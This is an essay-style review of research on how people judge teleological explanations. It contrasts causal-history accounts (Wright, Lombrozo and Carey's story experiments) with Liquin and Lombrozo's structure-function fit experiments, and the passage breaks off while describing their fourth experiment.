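# Structure-function fit and causal history as grounds for accepting teleological explanations

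## Two reasons to believe that a thing exists for a purpose

A teleological explanation (from the Greek *telos*, meaning end or goal) explains why something exists, or why it is the way it is, by citing a function, purpose or goal. People offer such explanations every day, saying that kangaroos have long tails for balance, that a clock has hands to show the time, or that a woman is running to catch her bus. Most sound right, but a few sound absurd. The best-known absurd one comes from Voltaire's *Candide* (1759), in which Pangloss, a tutor who believes that everything exists for the best possible end, says that "the nose is formed for spectacles, therefore we wear spectacles".

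Pangloss is right that a nose suits spectacles very well. It gives them a ridge to rest on, just below the eyes and midway between the ears. Spectacles also suit the nose, with their curved bridge and two small pads. The fit alone therefore doesn't show which of the two exists for the sake of the other. That depends on how each came about. Spectacle makers curved the bridge to fit their customers' noses, whereas people had noses long before anyone ground a lens. The psychologists Liquin and Lombrozo, in *Structure-function fit underlies the evaluation of teleological explanations* (2018), describe the difference as one of direction. Sometimes a function shapes a structure, as with the curved bridge, and sometimes an existing structure shapes the function that people later find for it, as with the nose.

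In *The Philosophical Dictionary* (trans. H. I. Woolf, 1924), Voltaire insists that clocks exist to tell the hour and eyes to see. He mocks the ancient philosophers Epicurus and Lucretius, who held that nobody made the eye for seeing and that people simply put their eyes to that use once they noticed they could. Voltaire accepted this kind of explanation for the nose's use in holding up glasses, but they applied it to every organ. To distinguish true purposes from other effects, he proposed that an effect is the true end of a thing only if it occurs at all times and in all places. By this test, the ocean does not have tides in order to help ships into port, because there were not always ships.

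The test gives the right answer for ships and spectacles, but it also counts some effects as purposes when they are not. Hearts have always made a throbbing sound, yet hardly anyone thinks that animals have hearts in order to make it. An effect can be as old as the thing that produces it without having helped bring that thing about.

### Mechanisms, histories and fit

Teleological explanations are usually contrasted with mechanistic ones, which cite a thing's parts or the causal process that produced it. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld, in *Mechanistic Versus Functional Understanding*, give examples of both. A fawn has white spots because of its genes and its environment before birth (mechanistic), or to hide from predators on sun-flecked ground (teleological). An alarm clock beeps because a circuit has closed between a power source and a buzzer (mechanistic), or to wake its owner (teleological).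 Both explanations in a pair can be true, and someone who knows only one is missing something.

Two teleological explanations of the same feature can conflict. The aye-aye, a primate of Madagascar, has a very long, very thin middle finger. It taps along logs to find grubs, then pulls them out with this finger. Liquin and Lombrozo compare this with a legend of the Sakalava people, in which the aye-aye creeps through thatched roofs at night and uses the finger to cut a blood vessel in the people sleeping below. A long, thin finger seems suited to either job. If the grub explanation is right, as biologists think, it is because thin fingers helped the ancestors of today's aye-ayes to eat and so became common among them.

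Two things might lead somebody to accept that a feature exists for a purpose. One is the belief that the feature's effect played a part in its causal history, meaning the process by which a thing or feature came to be, such as design, natural selection or accident. The other is structure-function fit, which is how well a thing's form suits a given function. Fur is well suited to keeping warm but poorly suited to detecting odours, since a coat of soft, densely packed hairs doesn't help with smelling.

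Structure-function fit and a causal history that supports the explanation often occur together. Wings, for example, are aerodynamic because selection favoured the ones that flew well. But either can occur without the other, and Liquin and Lombrozo give an example of each case. Earthworm tunnels are excellent for aerating soil, but worms dig to find food and get away from the sun, and the benefit to the soil is incidental. Peacocks do fan their feathers to attract mates, but a person seeing the display for the first time might not find the feathers particularly suited to that purpose. Liquin and Lombrozo therefore call fit a defeasible cue, meaning evidence that supports a conclusion but that further information can overturn. Learning why worms dig, for example, gives a person reason to discount the fit between their tunnels and aeration.

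### Explaining the present by the future

Whether teleological explanations can explain anything is an old puzzle. It seems reasonable to say that people have kidneys to filter the blood, but a kidney has to be in the body before it can filter anything. According to Garson's *Function and Teleology*, it is hard to see how a capacity to filter blood could explain why the kidney is there unless the future can influence the present. Philosophers call this the problem of backwards causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) reports that the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr still listed it in 1988 among the reasons such notions remain controversial in biology, along with the suspicion that they attribute a mind to things that have none.

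There are two standard repairs, and each replaces the later effect with something earlier.

One way to avoid explaining an action by something that happens after it is to appeal to a prior intention. In *Functional explanation and the function of explanation*, Lombrozo and Carey (2006) trace this move to the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, and illustrate it with Aristotle crossing the road to get to the other side. His arrival comes after the crossing and so cannot have caused it, but his earlier intention to get there can. "To get to the other side" is shorthand for that intention. If a cart knocked Aristotle down halfway, it would still be true that he set out in order to reach the other side, so the explanation does not depend on his arrival.

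The same solution works for artifacts, where the intention is the maker's. It works for kidneys only if somebody designed them. Thomas Aquinas thought God had designed them, and he argued for God's existence from the apparent purposes of mindless things. Kant agreed that purposes of this kind require a prior idea in some mind, but on one of the views he expressed, they could then only guide research and could not be part of a scientific explanation.

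The other repair appeals to a process of selection that is sensitive to effects, and it needs no mind. In the fawn's case, some fawns in the past had spots that hid them from predators. These fawns were more likely to survive and breed, and their descendants inherited the spots. A newborn fawn therefore has spots because they camouflaged earlier fawns, so the explanation doesn't require an effect to precede its cause. It holds even if a predator eats the newborn on its first morning. Learning by reward can have the same form, as when a rat presses a lever today because earlier presses brought food.

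Selection among past copies has trouble explaining the purposes of new inventions. The first pair of spectacles had no ancestors, but it had a purpose because its maker had one in mind. The philosopher Larry Wright wanted a notion that covered both makers and natural selection. He called it a consequence etiology, meaning a causal history in which a feature is there because it has the effect in question. If somebody intended the feature to have that effect, the consequence etiology is a design etiology. Spectacles have a design etiology with respect to sitting on noses. Noses have no consequence etiology with respect to holding up spectacles, since nobody designed them to do that and natural selection didn't favor them for it.

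Under both repairs, a teleological explanation is an indirect causal explanation. It cites an effect, and the listener has to supply the intention or selection that connects the effect to the thing. The psychology is interesting because a listener may not supply either one.

### Three questions about the same sentence

We can ask three questions about the claim that animals have hearts to pump blood. The descriptive question, which a psychologist can study, is whether people accept the claim and what leads them to do so. The normative question is whether they should accept it, given the evidence they have. The metaphysical question is what about the world makes the claim true, if it is true.

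In 1628 William Harvey announced that the function of the heart is to drive the blood around the body in a circle. He based this on what he could observe of the heart and its motion, and it would be harsh to call his belief unjustified. But Garson reports that probably the most widely held theory among philosophers bases biological functions on natural selection, which Harvey had never heard of. If that theory is right, what made his claim true was a history that played no part in his reasons for believing it. Some philosophers object that Harvey must then have meant something quite different by "function" from what a modern biologist means. Ruth Millikan, who defends a theory of this kind, replies that she is not analysing what anyone means by the word, and that her definition is more like the statement that water is H₂O, which people did not need to know to talk sensibly about water.

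These questions are easy to confuse. If experiments show that people judge teleological explanations by fit, it does not follow that fit makes those explanations true, or even that people are reasonable to rely on it. Likewise, even if only a history can make such an explanation true, people may not think about history at all. Lombrozo and Carey keep the questions separate by treating Wright's theory, which he meant as an account of when teleological explanations are legitimate, as a hypothesis about what ordinary people require. They also point out that some philosophers reject the use of functions to explain why a thing exists. Those philosophers may be right that people should not explain things this way, but people do so all the time.

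Children are more likely than adults to accept teleological explanations without justification. Young American and British children will agree that lions exist to go in the zoo and that rocks are pointy so that animals won't sit on them. Psychologists call these explanations scientifically unwarranted because the effect they cite played no part in producing the thing. This makes them useful in experiments, since anyone who accepts one must be relying on something other than a true belief about the thing's history.

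### Being for something

The difference between "X is for F" and "X is there because it does F" also matters for interpreting the experiments, because the first claim can be true when the second is false.

In *Teleology beyond explanation*, Joo, Yousif and Knobe imagine an out-of-date dictionary in a university department. Nobody looks words up in it any more. Everybody uses it to hold the conference room door open and thinks that this is all anyone should use it for. An observer could well conclude that the dictionary is now for holding the door open, but would not conclude that it has hundreds of pages of definitions for that purpose. It has them because somebody wanted a book for looking up words. Its present use has changed what the dictionary is for, but not the history that explains its features.

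A purpose attribution is a judgment that a thing is for something. It need not explain anything. Joo and colleagues give the example "trees are for providing oxygen", which a person might sensibly assert while having no view about why there are trees. A past function can also help explain why a thing exists without giving that thing a purpose. Some cave fish have a small cyst where their ancestors had an eye. The cyst is there partly because eyes once helped those ancestors see, but it is not for seeing, or apparently for anything.

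English does little to distinguish the two claims. Someone who says "Kangaroos have long tails for balance" may be explaining why kangaroos have long tails or just describing what the tails do. So researchers who ask people what a thing is for can get different answers from researchers who ask why it is the way it is, without the two sets of answers contradicting each other.

### The dispute

Before 2006, psychologists mostly described adults' acceptance of teleological explanations by subject matter. Western adults accept them for artifacts and the parts of animals but not for rocks and mountains. Lombrozo and Carey attributed this difference to causal history. They claimed that people accept a teleological explanation only when they think the function helped bring about the thing it explains. They added that the process by which it did so must follow some general pattern.

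In 2018, Liquin and Lombrozo claimed that people evaluate these explanations at least partly by structure-function fit, which they can often judge while knowing little or nothing about how the thing came to be. Lombrozo was also an author of the 2006 paper, and the 2018 paper does not retract its claim. It presents fit as a sign that a suitable history probably lies behind the match, because good matches seldom come about by accident. But people may rely on this sign without thinking about the history it indicates. Someone struck by how well the aye-aye's thin finger suits extracting grubs may be drawing a quick conclusion about the animal's ancestors, or may never have thought about ancestors at all.

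## The case for causal history

Lombrozo and Carey's hypothesis came from a book that Larry Wright published in 1976, *Teleological Explanations*. Wright proposed that a function F explains a thing X if, and only if, two conditions hold:

1. F is a consequence of X.
2. X is there because it results in F.

This analysis is very short. Godfrey-Smith (1993) recalls in *Functions* that by the 1960s his colleagues had got used to definitions of function at least six lines long.

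The first condition rules out very little, since even throbbing is a consequence of having a heart. The second excludes throbbing because it made no difference to whether an animal's ancestors lived or bred.

Design meets both conditions. Suppose a gardener sharpens the tip of a spade to kill weeds at the root. The point damages roots, and it is there because it does, since the gardener would otherwise have left the tip blunt. Natural selection also meets both conditions. The fawn's spots, for example, would not have spread if they had been no good for hiding.

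As philosophy, the analysis has trouble with some odd cases. Godfrey-Smith describes one, adapted from the philosopher Christopher Boorse, in which a small rock in a fast stream holds up a larger rock and would wash away if it didn't. The small rock is there because it holds up the larger one, so by Wright's conditions that is its function, which seems wrong. Ruth Millikan avoids the problem by attributing functions only to things that belong to a line of copies or descendants that has undergone some selection process. But her account doesn't cover everything Wright's did. If an animal learns from its own experience to rely on some inner signal, the signal may well be there because of what it indicates, even though it doesn't belong to such a line.

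*Wright on Teleological Descriptions of Goal-Directed Behavior* (2022) denies that intentional human action has a consequence etiology. This view is understandable, since Aristotle's intention would take him into the road even if crossing it did not get him to the other side. Lombrozo and Carey side with Wright, but their experiments don't depend on who is right, because a definition can have counterexamples and still describe what ordinary people require of a teleological explanation.

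### Sally's caves

Lombrozo and Carey had to address the rival view that adults judge teleological explanations by the kind of thing being explained, rather than by its causal history. Everyday examples make the two views hard to tell apart. People design artifacts, and selection shaped most animal parts, so the kinds of thing that adults credit with purposes usually have the right history. But features of a single object can differ in their history. A teapot's handle is there for holding, while an accidental scratch on the spout isn't there for anything. Earlier experimenters had told people what they were explaining but not how it came about, so adults who accepted purposes for noses and refused them for rocks could have been responding to the kind of thing or guessing at its history.

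Lombrozo and Carey wrote stories that supplied causal histories for artifacts (satellite dishes, spades, hats), animal parts (cats' ears, gophers' claws, dogs' noses) and non-living natural things (caves, rocks, dirt). Thirty-six Harvard undergraduates read three stories each, and each story covered a different category and a different kind of history.

The cave stories show how this worked. Sally owns a canyon park where tourists picnic in the caves. They like the large caves best, because large caves echo. In the design version, Sally enlarges all her caves so that they will echo more loudly. In the popularity version, she doesn't know the echoes are why tourists prefer the large caves, but she notices the preference and enlarges the rest. In the accident version, she enlarges the caves by mistake while reinforcing them for safety, and the tourists are still delighted.

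The design version has a design etiology. The popularity version has a consequence etiology but no design etiology. The echoes drew the tourists, and the tourists' preference prompted Sally to enlarge the caves. She would have left the caves alone without the echoes, but she never had echoes in mind. In the accident version, the echoes played no part in the enlargement.

After each story came a question, in this case why Sally's caves are large, and five possible answers. The teleological answer was that larger caves produce audible echoes. Two others were that Sally wanted them that way and that Sally enlarged them (or, in the accident version, accidentally enlarged them). The remaining two were irrelevant, for instance that tourists go sightseeing. Students could accept as many answers as they liked, and rated each one they accepted from 1 to 7 for how satisfying it was. Taking all the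 stories together, they accepted the three serious answers at these rates:

| Answer | Design | Popularity | Accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| The useful effect (larger caves echo) | 86% | 50% | 17% |
| The person's wish (Sally wanted them that way) | 89% | 92% | 17% |
| The process (Sally enlarged them) | 100% | 92% | 97% |

The top row is the best evidence for causal history, because the caves echo and the tourists enjoy the echoes in all three versions. Acceptance of the teleological answer still fell from 86% when the echoes were Sally's aim, to 50% when they influenced her without her knowing it, to 17% when they had no influence. A student who judged the answer only by what large caves are good for would have given the same verdict each time. Students who accepted the answer also found it more satisfying in the design stories (5.8 on average) than in the popularity stories (4.2).

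Once students knew the history, they were not reliably more willing to accept teleological explanations for hats and claws than for caves and rocks. Someone might object that a person had altered the thing in every story, which makes even the caves artifacts of a sort. Lombrozo and Carey reply that being an artifact can't then be enough to make a teleological explanation acceptable, since most students rejected one for ordinary hats and tools whose useful feature came about by accident. That seems right, but subject matter may still have a modest influence, which an experiment with 36 people could easily miss.

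About one student in six accepted the teleological answer even in the accident stories, which doesn't fit well with the view that people always require a causal role. Only six people did this, too few to tell why. Some may have cared only that the feature was useful. Others may have thought the question was asking what is good about large caves. A few may have been careless, since the same proportion agreed that the accidental feature was what its maker wanted, and 8% accepted a remark that was true but irrelevant.

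Structure-function fit is also constant across the three versions, since a large cave suits echoing equally well however it became large. Differences in fit therefore can't explain the fall in acceptance. For the same reason, the experiment can't show whether fit matters. Lombrozo and Carey neither measured nor varied it, and the features in their stories all suit their effects fairly well. Pointed spades pierce roots, and glow-in-the-dark hats are easy for drivers to see. In none of their stories does somebody deliberately give a thing a feature badly suited to its job, so students might have rejected an explanation with poor fit even if the feature had the right causal history. Liquin and Lombrozo later varied fit and found that it affected people's judgments.

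### Why half refused the popularity story

By Wright's conditions, teleological explanations should have been as acceptable in the popularity stories as in the design stories. In *Teleological Explanation*, an early summary of the work, Lombrozo and Carey (2003) report that they had predicted this, because they expected people to accept a teleological explanation whenever the function helped to bring about the thing explained. But half the students rejected the teleological explanation in the popularity stories.

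Those students may simply have lost track of the story, which is roundabout because Sally responds to the echoes without knowing about them. To check, Lombrozo and Carey gave 32 students two popularity stories each. In one, Fred is a genetic engineer who sells weed-eating gophers. Customers prefer gophers with pointy claws because the claws damage weed roots as the animals dig. Fred doesn't know about the root damage, but he sees what sells and gives all his gophers pointy claws. The students judged the usual answers and also said whether Fred would probably have decided differently if pointy claws did not damage roots.

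Most students had followed the story. 81% agreed that Fred would have decided differently, but only 53% accepted that the gophers have pointy claws because the claws damage roots. Even among those who rejected this explanation, about 70% agreed about Fred. Thinking about the claws' effect didn't change students' minds either, as they were no more willing to accept the teleological answer in their second story than in their first. They weren't guessing, because 28 of the 32 gave the same verdict both times. People seem to really disagree about such cases, and each person's view seems fairly stable.

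The same experiment gives some further support to Wright's second condition. Only three students accepted the teleological explanation while denying that the effect had made a difference to Fred's decision. So nearly everyone who accepted the explanation thought the function had played a causal role, though many who thought so still rejected the explanation.

Perhaps, then, some people want a teleological explanation to involve a designer. Sally and Fred act deliberately, but neither intends the useful effect. If that put students off, they should prefer explanations of features that breeders selected on purpose to explanations of features that arose by natural selection. Lombrozo and Carey tested this with 36 students, each of whom read one story. Some read that anthropologists, worried that a species of lemur was too bad at catching bugs to survive, bred from the animals with the largest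 eyes. Others read that large-eyed lemurs had caught more bugs and left more offspring without human help. The question was why today's lemurs have large eyes. Two other pairs of stories were about a fish's dark colour and a bird's sharp beak.

Students accepted the teleological answer 94% of the time when they read about natural selection and 78% of the time when they read about breeding. The difference could be due to chance, but acceptance was not higher when there was a designer. The students also understood how the two processes differed, since everyone who read about breeding agreed that the anthropologists wanted the animals that way, and nobody who read about natural selection did.

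Lombrozo and Carey point out two weaknesses in this result. First, many people misunderstand natural selection and may think of it as something like a designer's intention. Nobody accepted the answer that the animals themselves wanted the feature, but people could still have been imagining a purposeful Nature. Second, people have heard explanations like "lemurs have large eyes to see in the dark" all their lives, and may accept them out of habit.

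### Making the process predictable

Natural selection and ordinary design are familiar ways for a useful effect to bring about a feature, but the process in Sally's story is not. Anyone who knows that tourists like echoes can guess that a cave owner who knows this too will enlarge her caves. To guess that Sally, who doesn't know this, will do the same, they would have to know that her visitors are choosy and that she copies whatever is popular without asking why, which few people would assume about a stranger.

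Lombrozo and Carey therefore tried to make the popularity process look predictable without changing the story that people had to judge. They gave 36 people three stories in sequence. In the stories about Fred, he first notices that gophers with a high metabolism sell best, and breeds only those, not realising that they eat more weeds. He then does the same with large noses, unaware that these improve the gophers' sense of smell. The pointy claws appear only in the third story. Another 36 people read just that final story. Of these, 58% accepted the teleological explanation, compared with 81% of those who read all three.

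Reading three stories in a row might by itself draw attention to useful effects. As a check, another 18 people read three accident stories in a row, and three of the 18 accepted the teleological answer to the last one. In the first experiment, three out of twelve people had accepted it for the same stories, so repetition had not raised acceptance.

This comparison leaves one doubt, because the extra examples also raised acceptance of the plain mechanistic answer, that Fred had genetically modified the gophers, by almost exactly the same amount, from 75% to 97%. Lombrozo and Carey suggest that repetition made every cause in the story look more regular, but people may also have become more willing to accept any answer that was true to the story. The accident stories can't rule this out, because the teleological answer wasn't true to those stories.

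Their last experiment tested whether people disagree about the popularity stories because some of them find the process more predictable. If so, those who accept the explanation should be less surprised to see the process again. In one story, Carl sells hats to joggers. He notices that bright ones sell well, without realising that they make joggers visible to drivers, and brings out a glow-in-the-dark range. After judging the explanation of why the hats glow, people read on the next page that Carl had also started ordering lots of introductory yoga books. These were selling well, although he had no idea that joggers were buying them for the stretches.

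Thirty-six students took part. Those who had accepted the teleological explanation rated the follow-up story as more plausible than did those who had rejected it (6.2 against 5.5 out of 7). Among those who had accepted it, students who found the explanation more satisfying also tended to find the follow-up more plausible. Both results fit the proposal, but the first is weak because it is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which ignores the possibility of a difference in the opposite direction.

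### A causal role and a general process

Lombrozo and Carey concluded from the five experiments that adults accept a teleological explanation when it meets two requirements. The function must have played a causal role in bringing about what it explains, as Wright thought. The process through which it did so must also be general, meaning that it follows a predictable pattern. In 2003 they had called this second requirement familiarity. Generality is the better word, because few people can be familiar with sellers of engineered gophers, and two earlier examples were enough to make Fred's behaviour look like a pattern.

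They admit that the pair of requirements looks as if it was devised afterwards to fit the data. To give it a rationale, they propose that explanations are useful because people can apply them to new cases, to predict or change what will happen. They call this idea Explanation for Export. Someone explaining a forest fire will mention an unattended campfire but not oxygen, though the fire needed both. Every forest has oxygen, whereas knowing about unattended campfires helps people predict and prevent the next fire. Similarly, a function is worth mentioning if functions of that sort regularly affect what people or nature produce. Knowing about an effect that mattered only through some peculiar chain of events is not much help with the next case.

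This would also explain why subject matter had seemed so important. Artifacts and animal parts usually come from design and natural selection, processes people already recognise. Caves and rocks seldom owe their features to a useful effect. When one of them does, the process is likely to look like a fluke, and people may reject the teleological explanation even though its causal claim is true. A requirement of generality therefore makes living and non-living things look more different than their histories alone would.

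Lombrozo and Carey's account also handles Boorse's rock sensibly. The small rock stays put because it supports the large one, but there is no general process by which streams put supports under rocks. If the account is right, most people should deny that the small rock is there to hold up the large one, but Lombrozo and Carey did not test this.

The first requirement has much better support than the second. The drop from 86% to 17% between the design and accident stories is very large, and later work with other materials supports the same conclusion. Joo and colleagues asked 800 adults about artifacts that a town had put to a new use, and the adults rated the original purpose well above the new one as an explanation of the artifacts' features. The case for generality depends on smaller differences between small groups. The five experiments had about 230 participants in total, most of them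 students at Harvard or other selective universities. Apart from natural selection, every unintended consequence etiology they read about followed one template, in which somebody notices that a thing is popular and copies it without knowing why. People might react differently to other cases, such as an animal that learns by reward or a custom that survives because it happens to keep a village healthy.

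The wording may have favoured causal history too. The teleological answers in the cave, gopher and hat stories all begin with "because", which encourages people to think about causes. "Sally's caves are large for producing echoes" is clumsier, but it is closer to "kangaroos have long tails for balance", and people could accept a sentence like that without thinking about causes.

More important, every participant had just read how the feature came about. The experiments show that people use a thing's history when they are told it. A zoo visitor looking at an aye-aye can see its long, thin finger and perhaps a sign about grubs, but usually has to judge an explanation of what the finger is for without being told how it came about.

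## What structure-function fit is and how it was tested

Lombrozo and Carey varied how a feature had come about but not how well its structure fit its function. In the first four experiments of their 2018 paper, Liquin and Lombrozo used the same history, evolution by natural selection, in every explanation. Some explanations mentioned no function, and others mentioned one that suited the feature well or badly.

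Fit is how well a form suits a particular function. A giraffe's long neck suits reaching high leaves but would be poor for digging. Fit also comes in degrees. A metal weight is fairly good for holding down paper, while a feather is useless for it. Most people would probably find a butterfly's wings better suited to flying than to controlling its temperature, regardless of which function the wings evolved to serve.

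Judging fit takes some knowledge of how things work, since somebody who had never noticed that heavy things stay put could not tell a good paperweight from a bad one. But it doesn't take much knowledge. Liquin and Lombrozo cite evidence that children notice relations between form and function at eighteen months and draw inferences from them by the age of two. Some primates and crows can choose a tool by checking whether its physical properties suit the task.

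### Fit and other good things about a feature

A feature and a function can both be valuable even if the feature doesn't suit the function. Liquin and Lombrozo invented an animal called the yugren, which has large paws. Suppose someone says that yugrens have large paws for detecting nearby predators. Large paws may well be useful, and detecting predators is vital, but the explanation still sounds odd because large paws don't seem to help much with detecting anything. Balancing on rocky ground is probably less vital, but large paws suit it much better.

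People might like the explanation about balance because they think large paws suit balancing, or just because they think balance is useful to an animal. Liquin and Lombrozo therefore measured five alternative explanations to fit: how good it is to have the feature, how good it is to perform the function, and how important the function is for survival, for successful reproduction and for attracting mates.

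An object can also perform a function well without its structure fitting that function. The old dictionary that Joo and colleagues describe holds a door open well, though its pages of alphabetised words have nothing to do with holding doors open. Good fit also doesn't guarantee that people will accept a purpose attribution. Korman and Khemlani (2020) point out in *Teleological generics* that people don't accept that eyes are for blinking, even though eyes are well suited to it.

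### Asking people about fit

To measure fit, Liquin and Lombrozo first defined it for participants and gave two examples, a giraffe's long neck for reaching high food and a human hand with an opposable thumb for grasping. Participants then rated fit on a seven-point scale, for example how well yugrens' large paws fit the function of balancing on rocky ground. The question included nothing about why yugrens have large paws.

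Liquin and Lombrozo gave each of four invented animals a feature. They used a pilot test to choose two functions for each feature, one with high fit and one with low fit.

| Animal and feature | High-fit function | Low-fit function |
|---|---|---|
| Yugren: large paws | Balancing on rocky ground | Detecting when predators are nearby |
| Spirk: speckled feathers | Blending in with the surroundings | Communicating with other spirks |
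| Tellop: thick fur | Keeping warm | Spotting prey in dim light |
| Pomah: sharp teeth | Defending against predators | Swimming in rivers with a strong current |

Some of the low-fit functions fit worse than others. Thick fur doesn't help an animal see in the dark, but many real birds signal to each other with their feathers. This isn't a serious problem, because the main analyses used each participant's own ratings of fit instead of the two columns. Inventing the animals also avoided a weakness in Lombrozo and Carey's lemur stories. Participants had never heard what a yugren's paws are for, so they couldn't accept an explanation of them out of habit.

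### Less interest in mechanism

If people judge a teleological explanation by fit, they need to know the form and the function but little about how the form came about. Liquin and Lombrozo therefore predicted that mentioning a function would make people care less about how much mechanistic detail an explanation contained.

Another reason to expect this comes from a comparison that Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld borrow from the psychologist William James. Iron filings move straight towards a magnet, and if there is a wall in the way they stay pressed against it. Romeo also moves towards Juliet, but if there is a wall between them he will climb it or find a way round. Explaining his route by his wish to reach her picks out the one thing that would have stayed the same had the wall been somewhere else, while how he moved his muscles hardly matters.

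Liquin and Lombrozo also cite two earlier findings. Lombrozo asked people whether one event caused another. How the first event physically led to the second (by producing it directly or by removing something that would have prevented it) mattered less to their judgments when the cause acted intentionally or was fulfilling its function. Alter, Oppenheimer and Zemla found that people who were led to think about functions overestimated their understanding of mechanisms even more than usual.

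In Experiment 1, 201 American adults each read one explanation of one animal's feature and rated, from 1 to 7, how satisfying it would be if it were true. For yugrens, the shortest version was that they have large paws because of evolution by natural selection. In a longer version, yugrens had once varied in paw size, and those with larger paws were more likely to reproduce. The longest added that paw size is partly heritable, so large paws became more common. At each length, some explanations also included a function, that large paws are better for balancing on rocky ground.

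When explanations didn't include a function, people found the more detailed ones clearly more satisfying. When they did, detail made a smaller difference, which could have been due to chance. The gap between those two effects was statistically significant (p = 0.001). But average ratings were close to 6 out of 7 whenever the explanation included a function, so detail may have had little room to raise them.

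In Experiment 2, Liquin and Lombrozo asked 178 adults to compare two explanations. For example, Anne briefly explained why tellops have thick fur, and Beth explained in more detail why pomahs have sharp teeth. Participants rated whose answer was more satisfying on a scale from −3 (a strong preference for the less detailed answer) to 3 (a strong preference for the more detailed one). One group read no functions. A second read a specific function for each feature, such as keeping tellops' bodies warm. A third read only that each feature served an important function. The fourth read an extra statement, unrelated to function, about how differences in reproduction had gradually changed the population.

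On average, people preferred the more detailed answer by 1.53 points. This preference was 1.80 points weaker among those who read specific functions than among those who read none, and 1.09 points weaker among those who read an unspecified function. The extra statement about populations made no reliable difference, although it was about mechanism and one might have expected it to satisfy some of the desire for detail. The effect therefore does not come from simply adding a sentence to both answers.

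The effect of the unspecified function is harder to explain. If people care less about detail because they are judging fit instead, being told only that there is some important function should have had no effect, because nobody can judge how well thick fur suits a function without knowing what the function is. But it had more than half the effect of being told a specific function.

### Whether the function brings the mechanism with it

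A more basic worry about Experiments 1 and 2 is that the function was part of the mechanism. Better balance on rocky ground explains why large-pawed yugrens bred more successfully. Someone who understands natural selection could also work out much of the longer explanation from the function alone. People who read a function may therefore have cared about mechanism as much as ever, but felt they already knew it.

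Liquin and Lombrozo tested this in a supplementary experiment, S1, using mechanisms that nobody could work out from a function. In one explanation, yugrens have large paws because a gene called YN5 leads to the creation of a protein and an enzyme, and the enzyme's effect on the protein causes large paws. Knowing that large paws help with balance doesn't help anyone infer this mechanism. When the explanations contained no functions, people preferred the more detailed one by 0.92 points on average. When they did, the preference was only 0.02 points. If people were less interested in detail only because they had inferred it from the function, the preference should have stayed the same.

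Other evidence also makes it unlikely that people treat a function as implying its mechanism. McCarthy, Courtney and Keil (2024), in *Strong but wrong*, asked 60 adults about things like laser welders and the swim bladders of fish, and found that they thought knowing how a thing works implies knowing what it is for, more than the reverse. This support is only indirect, because how a swim bladder works is a different question from how fish came to have one.

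So naming a function does seem to make people less interested in mechanism. This doesn't show that they are judging fit, because a "why" question can be a request for a purpose or for a process. In *Implicit questions shape information preferences*, Joo, Yousif and Keil (2020) gave 100 adults questions such as why the mononykus, a dinosaur, has such a long tail, and asked what the person asking each question really wanted to know. When the questions were about animals, people chose the purpose of the feature 86% of the time and how it came about 14% of the time.

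Liquin and Lombrozo asked questions of the same form, such as "Why do yugrens have large paws?" If participants took these as questions about purpose, those who read a function already had their answer and didn't need more about genes or breeding, while the rest had only the mechanism as a possible answer. Even an unspecified function would partly answer the question, which might be why it had part of the effect. This explains Experiments 1, 2 and S1 more simply than fit does, and those experiments can't rule it out because they didn't compare functions that suited a feature with functions that didn't.

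### Fit against five rivals

In Experiment 3, 161 adults compared pairs of explanations as before. Most read explanations with functions, which now could have high or low fit. For example, one pair might include a brief explanation in which speckled feathers help spirks to blend in and a more detailed one in which large paws help yugrens to detect predators. If people care about fit, the poor fit between large paws and detecting predators should reduce the advantage the second explanation gets from its extra detail.

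After making the comparison, people who had read functions rated how well each feature fit its function and answered the questions about the five rivals. Liquin and Lombrozo subtracted each rating for the less detailed explanation from the corresponding rating for the more detailed one. Each one-point increase in the more detailed explanation's advantage in fit went with a 0.28-point increase in preference for it. A four-point advantage in fit therefore made about as much difference to preferences as including functions did in the same experiment (1.19 points). Fit accounted for 23% of the variance in preferences. An earlier version of the experiment, with 317 other people and no questions about the rivals, had given the same results for fit.

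People who thought that one of the two functions was the better thing to be able to do also tended to think that it had the better fit. The five rival ratings together accounted for 41% of the variance in fit ratings, leaving more than half unexplained. Fit therefore isn't the same as usefulness, but the overlap makes it hard to tell which rating was really predicting what people preferred.

Liquin and Lombrozo used dominance analysis to compare how well six ratings, including fit and the goodness of the feature, predicted people's preferences. As Azen (2000) describes it in *Inference for Predictor Comparisons*, the method compares predictors in pairs, by how much of the variance in an outcome they account for in a range of statistical models. To compare fit with feature goodness, researchers add each one separately to a model that contains neither and see which improves the model's predictions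 more. They repeat this with every combination of the other four ratings already in the model, from none to all four, which makes 16 comparisons. Fit completely dominates feature goodness only if it improves the predictions more in all 16.

It did, and it completely dominated the other four rivals too. To test how much this depended on who took part, Liquin and Lombrozo used a bootstrap. They repeated the analysis on 1,000 samples drawn at random from their own data, in each of which a participant could appear more than once or not at all.

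| Rating | Correlation with fit | Correlation with preference | Samples in which fit completely dominated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure-function fit | – | 0.48 | – |
| Goodness of the feature | 0.41 | 0.35 | 66% |
| Goodness of the function | 0.50 | 0.19 | 92% |
| Importance for reproduction | 0.43 | 0.35 | 75% |
| Importance for survival | 0.40 | 0.28 | 93% |
| Importance for attracting mates | 0.21 | 0.19 | 94% |

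Fit completely dominated the goodness of the feature in only 66% of samples, which is weak support. Feature goodness was not necessarily the better predictor in the other 34%, because a single reversal among the 16 comparisons rules out complete dominance. But another experiment of the same size could easily fail to show that fit completely dominates feature goodness, which is simply the opinion that, for example, large paws are good to have. Liquin and Lombrozo call feature goodness the closest competitor but maintain that the figures strongly suggest fit is the better predictor. That conclusion is fair for the function's goodness and its importance for survival or mating, but rather too strong for the other two predictors.

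Even so, the experiment is evidence against the idea that people simply like explanations that mention important functions. Detecting predators is important, but people liked the explanation less if they thought large paws were no good for it. The experiment also adds to the point about the word "why". A person who wants to know a purpose still has to decide whether the one offered is a good answer, and fit seems to be part of how people decide. But rated fit left most of the variance in preferences unexplained, and dominance analysis can rank only the measured cues.

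### Dorastic mintels

In Experiment 4, Liquin and Lombrozo replaced the features with nonsense phrases but kept the functions the same. Spirks had "dorastic mintels" instead of speckled feathers, and yugrens had "gleebling loozoids" instead of large paws. A participant might read that dorastic mintels are better for blending in with the surroundings.

The point was to see what people do when they have no form to judge. They might judge something else instead, such as how useful it is to blend in. Or they might imagine a form and judge how well it suits the function. If people do supply missing details in this way, that would explain the puzzle from Experiment 2, because someone who reads that thick fur serves an important function can easily think of such a function.

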